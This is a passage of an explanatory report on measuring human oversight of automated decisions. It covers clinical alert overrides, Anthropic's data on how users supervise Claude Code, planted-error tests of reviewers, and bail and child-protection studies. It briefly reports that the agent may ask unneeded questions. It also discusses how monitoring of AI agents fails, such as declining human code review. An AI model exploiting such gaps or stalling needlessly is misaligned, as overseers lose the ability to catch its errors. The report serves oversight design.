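Override rates may differ between departments because their patients differ. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process common painkillers. Emergency staff overrode 4% of their alerts, and rheumatologists overrode 57%. Prescribers overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such a drug before and about 4% when the patient had not. A rheumatologist whose patient already tolerates the drug has a good reason to keep prescribing it.

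O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the reasons doctors commonly recorded for overriding an alert, such as "Will monitor", revealed little about why they did so. Sometimes an override only postpones the decision. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and the most common reason was that they would measure the pressure again.

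Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, studied 382 alerts at a hospital emergency department in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert was appropriate and whether the doctor's response was, which gave counts for all four combinations.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode it |
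|---|---|---|
| Alert relevant to the patient | 13 | 15 |
| Alert not relevant | 8 | 340 |

Doctors overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and 340 of those 355 overrides were justified. Only 28 alerts were relevant, and doctors ignored 15 of them. In the insurer's terms, their missed error rate would be worse than 40%. The panel could not judge the response in six other cases. The sample came from 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, so neither rate describes the whole hospital.

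Park and colleagues also showed that the hospital's log undercounted overrides. The log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as followed by doctors. By the panel's count, at least 155 of these were also overrides, because the researchers included cases where a doctor canceled the order and placed the same one again within 48 hours. An insurer could have the same problem if a reviewer accepted a denial and then reopened the claim to pay it the next day.

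Research on alert fatigue, which means ignoring alerts because there are too many or because too few of them matter, still relies mostly on raw rates. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Ten reported an override rate, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues propose tracking the share of all alert responses that are appropriate and treating a lasting fall in that share from an earlier baseline as a sign of fatigue.

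Nobody has tested the proposal yet, and Park and colleagues' figures suggest it has a weakness. The panel judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate, but that figure would have fallen only to 89% if the doctors had ignored all 28 relevant alerts, because almost all the alerts were irrelevant. Where errors or relevant alerts are rare, an organization should track the detection rate separately.

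### Supervising an agent while it works

A claims reviewer makes one decision about each recommendation, but someone supervising an agent may face hundreds of small actions and has to choose when to look. The AI developer Anthropic studied those choices in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026.

The researchers used data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where they could follow whole sessions. They also used a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program) from the company's public API, through which other businesses connect their software to Anthropic's Claude models. The API data cover many more kinds of work, but the researchers could not link the calls into sessions. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the underlying conversations instead of reading them themselves.

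By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. The interruptions are some evidence that experienced users are still paying attention, though these users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. If Anthropic had counted only approvals, it might have concluded that they had stopped paying attention.

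These figures do not prove that individual users changed. They come from people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user who may have supervised differently from the start. The default setting also makes newcomers more likely to approve each action.

Only some interruptions of an AI agent would count as overrides of a wrong output. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% users already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed the requirements.

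The agent also stops by itself. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted more on complex tasks, but the agent's questions increased faster and were more frequent than interruptions. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the most common reasons for stopping were offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or access (12%) and seeking approval (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

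The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes inattention a less likely reason for the fall in interventions, although Claude judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

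In the API data, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people may do less checking per action on the tasks that are hardest to check.

The study covers one company's models, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can often test a result by running it. A claims reviewer can't test a decision about a damp ceiling that way. Sampling individual calls also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. Businesses may review results later without Anthropic seeing it. Anthropic, which sells these agents, argues from the findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action. The data support the narrower point that approval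 is not the only form of supervision, but they don't show which form works better because they don't include how many errors users missed.

### Testing the reviewers

An organization has to test its reviewers to find out what they miss. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, counts human review as a safeguard only if tests show that it works under realistic failures. Organizations can get such evidence in three main ways.

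| Test | What it measures | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors reviewers catch | Preparing realistic cases and stopping them from taking effect | Planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones |
| Blind second review | Missed errors and false overrides on real cases | A full new decision on each sampled case | Second reviewers make mistakes too |
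| Review time | Which acceptances were too quick for a proper reading | Little beyond keeping the log | Time with a file open is not the same as attention |

To plant errors, the insurer could copy old claims whose correct answers it knows, attach wrong recommendations and mix them into the reviewers' queue. If reviewers caught 120 of 200, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, give or take about 7 percentage points. At 10 minutes a claim, the reviews would take about 33 hours, plus preparation time. The insurer would also have to keep the planted claims out of its payment system and include enough claims with correct recommendations to measure false overrides.

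With both rates, it can estimate the agent's error rate from the ordinary override rate. The formula is the same one that corrects an AI grader's figures:

- Share of recommendations wrong = (override rate − false override rate) ÷ (detection rate − false override rate)
- (15% − 3.75%) ÷ (60% − 3.75%) = 20%

This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier and reviewers catch 80% of the planted ones, the insurer would estimate that 14.8% of recommendations were wrong and that its reviewers missed about 295 errors a month instead of 800.

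In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran such a test on AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, so the test separated good reviewers from bad ones. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were omissions. A test with only false statements would therefore have overstated the reviewers' performance. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

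*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies count the planted flaws that neither automated monitors nor staff catch. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test for other organizations. Its *Human review* guidance includes "mystery shopping" exercises, which use deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

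The ICO's work on recruitment gives the example of a manager who carefully considers promising candidates but clicks through the rejections of those with low scores. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated decisions under data protection law, even though a person clicked the button. An employer's overall override rate could look acceptable while the rate for rejected candidates was close to zero. Employers and insurers should therefore calculate the rate separately for each outcome.

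A blind second review applies the insurer's audit method to claims that people have already reviewed. The second reviewer sees neither the agent's decision nor the first reviewer's. The insurer could draw a random sample of 300 from the 8,500 claims where reviewers accepted the agent's decision. If 28 of those decisions were wrong, it would estimate about 790 missed errors a month, give or take 280. Reviewing the sample would take 100 hours at 20 minutes a claim. Estimating the number of false overrides would require a second sample, from the 1,500 claims where reviewers overrode the agent.

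The result also depends on how well experts agree. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed reported values from 0.79 to 0.97. Park and colleagues' raters reached only 0.47 on whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 on whether the doctor responded well, and settled their disagreements by discussion. With agreement that low, some of the "errors" in a second review would be differences of opinion.

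More checking is worthwhile if errors are common and serious enough to justify the effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model checked company financial statements. The model was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error. By that standard, the insurer should check its accepted claims again, since 9.4% are wrong, provided the second check finds the errors. The insurer's own calculation would have to include the harm a wrong decision does to the claimant.

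The model also checked more when the stated error rate was higher. If human reviewers behave the same way, a test with many planted errors will make them look more careful than they usually are.

Measuring review time requires no extra decisions, but it can identify only the clearest failures, such as a 40-page claim accepted in four seconds. Slower reviews are harder to interpret because the reviewer may have been reading or may have been away. Short reviews can also be useful; in *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught about a third of the planted errors with a single lookup. Review time is therefore best used to choose which acceptances to check again.

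### Code changes that came undone

Software companies have unusually good records of corrections. When a change causes trouble, a developer can undo it with another change, called a revert. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such records to study a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

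The company reached its target, with monthly pull requests per active developer rising from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier records and estimated that reverts per developer had grown by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. They found no sign of an unusual number of bug fixes in the 7 and 14 days after a developer's AI-written change.

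Reverted changes made up no larger a share of the total, which the researchers take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but the number of reverts per developer still rose by about 40%, so the company had more failed changes to deal with.

A revert also requires someone to notice a problem, and the company's developers were reading less of the code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady revert rate could mean that the automated reviewers were catching enough mistakes, or that people were finding fewer of the mistakes that remained.

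*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per line on pull requests that used AI as they had on all pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. The drop could mean that the code was cleaner or that reviewers were skimming.

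Revert rates also miss other problems. Developers often repair a faulty change with a new one instead of undoing it. Some defects appear only after months, and code that is hard to maintain may never be reverted. Rapid growth also distorts revert rates, as it does appeal rates. If reverts typically come a month after the original change and volume grows by 10% a month, dividing each month's reverts by that month's changes gives a rate about 9% too low.

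Some actions leave nothing to roll back. Nobody can unsend an email to a customer, for example. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible, so people could in principle undo most of an agent's mistakes if they found them. To learn how many it does find, an organization needs a different denominator:

- Share of errors corrected = wrong decisions later corrected ÷ all wrong decisions

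Suppose the insurer corrects 0.5% of the decisions its agent makes alone, but its audit found that 3.3% of those decisions were wrong. Even if every correction was justified, the insurer has fixed only about 15% of the errors, so the correction rate greatly understates the agent's error rate.

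## Whether human overrides improve decisions

The insurer's reviewers override 1,500 of the agent's 10,000 recommendations on escalated claims. If they had accepted every recommendation, 2,000 decisions would have been wrong. Their overrides fixed 1,200 of those but spoiled 300 that were right, which leaves 1,100 wrong decisions. The value of overrides is the difference between the two results:

- Value of overrides = errors if reviewers had followed every output − errors with their discretion
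- 2,000 − 1,100 = 900 errors avoided a month

The value can also be negative. If reviewers overrode the decisions on 1,500 randomly chosen claims, they would fix 300 errors and create 1,200, so the insurer would make 900 more errors than if nobody had reviewed the claims.

Whether the agent's recommendations help the reviewers is a separate question from whether overrides improve decisions. To answer it, the insurer would have to compare reviewers who see the recommendations with reviewers who don't. A tool can help reviewers even if they would do better still by always following it, and overrides can improve on a tool's recommendations even when seeing them doesn't help the reviewers. Some of the best studies answer only one of these questions.

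### Why the obvious comparison fails

A fair test of overrides compares the agent's decision with the reviewer's on the same claims. Of the 1,500 claims that the insurer's reviewers overrode, the agent got 80% wrong and the reviewers got 20% (300) wrong. If the insurer instead compared overridden claims with accepted ones, overriding would seem to double the risk of error, because only 9.4% of the accepted claims (800 of 8,500) had a wrong decision. That comparison leaves out the agent's errors that the overrides corrected.

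That comparison is harder to make in courts. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge, often using a risk score, decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved, which is the selective labels problem again. Judges also differ in leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will probably see more misconduct, even if the judge ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm.

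Researchers have used three kinds of evidence to get around these problems.

| Evidence | What it allows researchers to compare | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decides which reviewer gets a case | Reviewers with one another, and with the system | Outcomes in cases that nearly every reviewer refuses |
| Chance decides whether the reviewer sees the output | Decisions with and without the output | How the system would do alone |
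| A fault produces wrong scores | Responses to right and wrong scores that look the same | Whether ordinary errors are as easy to spot |

### Bail judges who got their cases by chance

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 62 judges worked in rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant got. An algorithm recommended release or detention using facts such as age and prior arrests. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations.

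The researchers wanted to know how much misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, would have followed if the algorithm had decided alone. They estimated this in four steps:

1. Take all defendants with risk scores at or below some cutoff. Some judges released nearly all of them and others released fewer.
2. Plot each judge's release rate for this group against the misconduct rate of the people released, then extend the line to a release rate of 100%. Because judges received similar defendants, the end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would be if everyone in the group went free. An algorithm with that cutoff would produce the same result.
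3. Repeat this for other cutoffs, to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's own release rate.
4. Subtract the algorithm's misconduct rate from the judge's. If the result is positive, the judge's discretion made decisions less accurate.

With a cutoff that released just over 80% of defendants, for example, the algorithm's estimated misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who released the same share and had a misconduct rate of 16% would have done 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm. Matching the release rates ensures that a judge doesn't look unskilled just for being lenient.

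Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 69% of judges would have done better releasing the same share of defendants at random, although that estimate is much less precise.

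Neither judges' override rates nor their years of experience predicted their skill. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release.

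These results depend on how well the line in step 2 predicts outcomes beyond the data. They also assume that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. The researchers got similar results with other ways of drawing the line and other definitions of misconduct. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extremes for everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that the share of judges who did worse was between 0% and 98%. The study is strong evidence, but only about one city's judges and one fairly simple algorithm.

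### A bail judge who saw the score in some cases

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in each case, instead of randomizing the judge. The assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from this trial.

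Nobody can tell whether cash bail was unnecessary for a particular person. But the trial can still measure whether seeing the score changed the amount of unnecessary bail. Call defendants "safe" if they would commit no misconduct on a signature bond. Random selection gives both groups about the same share of safe defendants, and every safe defendant gets either a signature bond or unnecessary bail. Therefore:

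- Change in unnecessary bail = −(change in safe defendants given a signature bond)

Suppose 60% of all defendants get a signature bond and commit no misconduct when the judge doesn't see the score, and 62% do when the judge sees it. Unnecessary bail must have fallen by two points, though its level in either group is unknown.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this extra agreement did not significantly change unnecessary bail, misconduct after a signature bond, or the two combined.

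Measuring the value of the judge's overrides also required comparing the judge's decisions with the recommendations alone. No group of defendants had its bail set by the formula, so the data allowed only upper and lower limits to be calculated for the difference. Even with only those limits, following every recommendation would have produced clearly more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

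Whether the judge was better overall depends on the weight given to an unnecessary bail relative to misconduct that bail might have prevented. For missed court dates, the judge working without the score was clearly better if one unnecessary bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed date. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better even if an unnecessary bail was only 0.35 times as bad as a new violent offense. The recommendations alone were not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

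The two studies compare judges with different standards, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict those from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A judge who was simply more lenient, with no better sense of who was risky, could do well in Ben-Michael's comparison but not in Angelova's. The Dane County results also come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. They concern only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*, so they cannot show how much judges vary.

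*Man and Machine*, a March 2026 review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Judges often override the scores, and the review found little sign that judges rely on them too much. It also found little evidence about when overrides help. The search was not exhaustive, and many of the underlying studies are weak. In a meta-analysis the review cites, more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

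Recommendations can have a large effect on decisions in marginal cases even when their average effect is modest. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. A reviewer's agreement with a system on a marginal case may therefore be partly due to the system's recommendation, so it is weak evidence that the recommendation was right.

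### Child protection workers

The best evidence that people can use a score well without simply following it comes from child protection. Social workers have only minutes to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills ran a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. They randomized by household, and a child stayed in the same group if someone reported the family again.

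For half of the families, teams of about five workers could look up a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, based on the family's past contact with the agency. Workers could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

Grimon and Mills measured the results with statewide hospital records, which did not depend on the workers' judgments. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but had not planned how to combine them. The share of children among the worst-off 1% on the index fell by 60%, but that analysis was also unplanned.

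Teams with the score investigated about the same share of reports as teams without it, but they investigated more of the children whom hospital records showed to be at risk of harm and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more children with high scores. The workers also knew what the caller had just alleged, which the score left out. State law requires an investigation when someone clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may have a high score although the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved workers from searching through old records and left them more time to consider what had changed in the family.

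The trial shows that workers made better decisions with the score than without it. It does not directly measure the value of their overrides, because the law did not allow a group in which the algorithm decided alone. In a separate estimate, Grimon and Mills concluded that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone, but this is weaker evidence than the trial itself.

An older study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), examined a similar tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which sometimes showed workers the wrong score in 2016 and 2017 because of a technical fault. The researchers recalculated the scores and found that, among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those where the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

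Workers were less successful when the score was too high. The tool flagged some cases to be investigated unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of all flagged cases, and still investigated 57% of those that should not have been flagged. They could look up the original records, which often contained the correct information that the tool had misread. An insurance reviewer who sees only the agent's summary of a claim would find such a mistake much harder to notice.

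### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Many laws assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's argument against them has five steps:

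1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms as long as a person oversees the decisions.
2. Oversight protects people from wrong decisions only if the overseers can recognize bad outputs and replace them with better decisions.
3. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and shift the blame for harm from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it.
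5. Governments should stop treating oversight as a safeguard by default. An agency should have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval first.

The first two steps are mostly sound, although governments also require oversight to protect dignity and due process, which may be worth protecting even if decisions get no more accurate. The argument depends most on the third step, for which Green cites experiments where people rejected good advice and followed bad advice, and where explanations made them trust wrong outputs more. The later finding that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm also supports this step.

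But this inference is too broad as a claim about people in general. One judge in ten did better than the algorithm, and the Colorado workers made better decisions while using their own judgment. Green acknowledges the Allegheny study as an exception and says it is an open empirical question how much oversight could improve with better design.

It isn't clear why some people's overrides improve decisions and others' don't. Extra information is not enough, because the bail judges had plenty of it and most used it badly. The Colorado workers discussed each case as a team, and their training included examples of when the score would be misleading. Grimon and Mills think group discussion may have helped, but their trial did not compare teams with people working alone.

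Green's recommendation is more convincing than the third step of the argument. If discretion prevents injuries in one place and increases misconduct in another, a law that only requires a person to be involved can't guarantee an improvement, so it is reasonable to ask an agency for evidence that its oversight works. But the best evidence comes from real use. Grimon and Mills needed a 17-month trial with real families, so a strict rule against using a system before its oversight has been shown to work would have to allow trials.

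The point about blame does not depend on the third step. Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the companies behind the software blamed its users. Even if the officers had usually caught such errors, the people who chose the system would still have had someone else to blame.

### What an insurer can estimate itself

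Unlike a court, an insurer can usually audit its decisions directly. To calculate the value of overrides, it doesn't need to check accepted claims, since their results would be the same if reviewers had no discretion. It can audit the overrides alone:

- Value of overrides = overrides that fixed a wrong output − overrides that spoiled a right one

An override that replaces one wrong decision with another counts as zero. Suppose experts check a random 300 of the 1,500 overrides and find that 240 fixed an error and 60 created one. The sampled overrides then removed a net 180 errors, which scales up to about 900 a month, give or take 140.

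This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In an extreme case, all 1,200 good overrides might have stopped payments the insurer didn't owe, while all 300 bad ones denied valid claims. If a wrongful denial is more than four times as bad as a wrongful payment, those overrides would have done more harm than good. The insurer should decide how much weight to give each type of error before it sees the results, so nobody can pick the weights that make the reviewers look best.

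To learn whether the agent's recommendations help its reviewers, the insurer can run its own version of the Dane County trial by hiding the recommendation on a random selection of escalated claims and auditing the final decisions in both groups. With 1,000 claims in each group, it could measure the difference in error rates to within about 3 percentage points. At 20 minutes a claim, the audit would take about 670 hours, so the insurer would run the test only occasionally.

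The average value of overrides can also hide large differences between reviewers. If 20 people share the escalated claims equally, each makes about 75 overrides a month. One might fix 70 errors and create 5, while another fixes 35 and creates 40. Both have an override rate of 15%, but the first prevents a net 65 errors and the second adds a net 5. To compare them fairly, the insurer has to assign claims at random, at least within each shift and type of claim. Otherwise, a senior reviewer who gets the hardest claims may look worse than a beginner.

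Even with random assignment, a month's figures for one reviewer are unreliable. An audit of 300 overrides would cover only 15 per person, and if 12 of those were appropriate, the estimate of 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Angelova and colleagues had a similar problem even with at least 100 cases per judge, so they reported the share of judges who did better or worse than the algorithm instead of ranking individuals.

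To check whether the differences were just luck, they also tested whether a judge's performance in the first half of the cases predicted performance in the second half. The correlation was 0.64 after they adjusted for statistical noise. An insurer could run the same test on several months of audits. If the same reviewers keep doing badly, the insurer could train them or require a second opinion before their overrides take effect. If the ranking of reviewers changes every time, the insurer would do better to look for the types of claim where overrides go wrong.

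## Rates of harmful outcomes

The insurer's agent wrongly denies about 1,000 claims a month when it decides alone. One of those claimants may wait a few weeks for $80, while another may spend the winter without heating. Both cases count equally in the error rate, so the insurer also has to measure the harm its decisions caused.

### Errors, near misses and harm

An error is a wrong output or decision, and harm is damage to someone's health, money, rights or other interests. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by luck. If a reviewer at an insurer overrides a wrong denial before the letter goes out, the case counts as an error and a near miss but not as harm.

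Harm can also occur without error, so an insurer that looks for harm only among its errors will miss some of it. Suppose a policy requires receipts, and the agent denies a claim from a family whose receipts burned along with their furniture. An audit would mark the denial as correct because it follows the policy, but the family still can't replace the furniture. Srivastava distinguishes this kind of harm, which comes from intended behavior, from harm caused by failures or by misuse, such as a thief using the agent to collect someone else's payment.

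Near misses happen more often than harm, so they can give an earlier warning. But the near-miss count, like the override rate, also depends on how many errors people notice.

### Severity, exposure and baseline

- Harmful outcome rate = harms of a stated kind and severity ÷ exposure

The insurer should define its severity classes before it sees any results. It might use these:

| Class | Example | Can the insurer undo it? |
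|---|---|---|
| Minor | A claimant waits three weeks for a small payment | Mostly, by paying |
| Serious | A claimant borrows money for an urgent repair | Partly, by also paying the interest |
| Severe | A claimant loses a home or needs hospital treatment | No |

Counting harms "at this level or worse" is safer than counting each class alone, because a change that turned serious injuries into deaths would otherwise look like an improvement in the serious class. Srivastava rates a harm as high-consequence if it is severe or irreversible, and keeps that rating even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

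Convenient signs of severity, such as whether a car was towed, can mislead. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal reports of crashes involving automated driving systems. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight, so a tow is a weaker sign of severity for a driverless car than for one with a human driver.

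Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, such as decisions or miles. It should cover the activity that carries the risk. If only denials can cause severe harm, dividing by all decisions would make the rate fall whenever the agent received more claims that were easy to approve.

The insurer also needs a baseline of what would have happened without the agent. If its staff would have wrongly denied 1,500 of the same claims, the agent's 1,000 wrong denials are 500 fewer than the baseline, though those 1,000 people still have a complaint. To attribute the difference to the agent, the insurer needs to assign claims randomly to the agent or to staff, the same method used to measure benefit.

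### Expected loss

Srivastava gives an identity for harm that comes from failures. It applies to one kind of failure in one version of a system:

- Expected loss per decision = probability of failure × probability of harm given failure × average severity of that harm

Take the failure to be a wrongful denial, which affects 1,000 of the 90,000 claims the agent decides alone, or 1.11%. Suppose 20% of those claimants borrow money for an urgent repair, and the loans cost them $300 on average:

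- 1.11% × 20% × $300 = $0.67 per decision, or about $60,000 a month

Each factor needs its own evidence.

| Factor | Evidence | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | A random audit of real decisions | Using test cases that are easier than real claims |
| Probability of harm given failure | Follow-up of a random sample of wrong decisions, and tests of safeguards with deliberate failures | Following up only people who complained |
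| Average severity | Loan costs, receipts or medical records of the people harmed | Relying on a few cases when one huge loss could outweigh them |

Tests of safeguards are usually small, so their results need cautious arithmetic. In a hypothetical example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 deliberate failures cause harm without a safeguard and 1 of 80 does with it. The raw rates suggest a 96% reduction in harm. Srivastava instead divides the upper confidence limit of the harm rate with the safeguard by the lower limit without it. The resulting ratio is 0.41, which supports a reduction of only 59%.

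The identity holds by definition and describes the average under fixed conditions. It is not a forecast, because the model, the weather or the mix of claims may differ next month. The factors can also rise together. A big storm could bring unusual claims that the agent often gets wrong and make builders scarce, so each wrongful denial does more damage.

An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. An expected loss of $60,000 a month could come from 200 small loans every month or from a rare disaster. Srivastava therefore asks for at least one stress scenario, such as a faulty update that denies every storm claim for a week, with an estimate of the loss it would cause but not necessarily its probability. The severity of some harms can't be meaningfully expressed as a number. Averaging severity scores from 1 to 5 as if they were dollars would be a mistake, but an insurer can still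 report the probability of reaching each level.

### When an audit finds no severe harm

Suppose the insurer draws a simple random sample of 1,000 of the 90,000 decisions, follows up each one, and finds no severe harm. The true number could still be well above zero. If a share p of all decisions caused severe harm, the chance of finding none in n decisions would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

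- Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
- 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) = 0.299%

So the audit is consistent with up to about 270 severe harms a month, which is an upper limit rather than an estimate. If the true number were 90, an audit of this size would still find none 37% of the time.

If the audit finds x cases, the exact limit is the value of p for which the chance of finding x or fewer is 5%:

- Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding the terms from i = 0 to x

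C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i decisions out of n. With one severe harm in 1,000 decisions, the limit rises to 0.47%, or about 425 cases a month.

Rearranging the zero-case formula gives the sample needed to rule out a chosen rate:

- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Rate to rule out | Cases a month at that rate | Decisions to audit, all without severe harm | Time at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
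| 1% | 900 | 299 | 100 hours |
| 0.1% | 90 | 2,995 | 1,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | 29,956 | 10,000 hours |

Choosing a better exposure can reduce this work. If only denials can cause severe harm, the insurer could draw all 1,000 decisions from the 10,000 denials. If it found no severe harm among them, the upper bound on severe harm would be about 30 cases a month instead of 270.

The calculation holds only if the auditors recognize every severe harm they come across. They may miss some, because claim files rarely record that somebody later lost a home. If they recognize 80% of severe harms, the limit for the original audit rises from about 270 to about 340.

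### Detecting a rise

An audit covers only one period, so an organization can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to notice when harm becomes more frequent. The chart adds up small excesses over the expected rate that would look unremarkable in any one week.

Suppose the insurer normally confirms one severe harm a week from complaints and follow-up calls, and wants to know quickly if that triples. Each week it updates a running score:

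- New score = the larger of 0 and (old score + this week's harms − k)

The allowance k lies between the normal weekly number, 1, and the number the insurer wants to detect, 3. The usual formula gives (3 − 1) ÷ ln(3/1) = 1.8, which the insurer rounds to 2. The score starts at zero, and the insurer investigates when the score reaches a threshold h, say 4. If the weekly counts are 1, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 4, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the insurer investigates in the sixth week.

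A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. If harms occur independently of one another, the average waiting times are:

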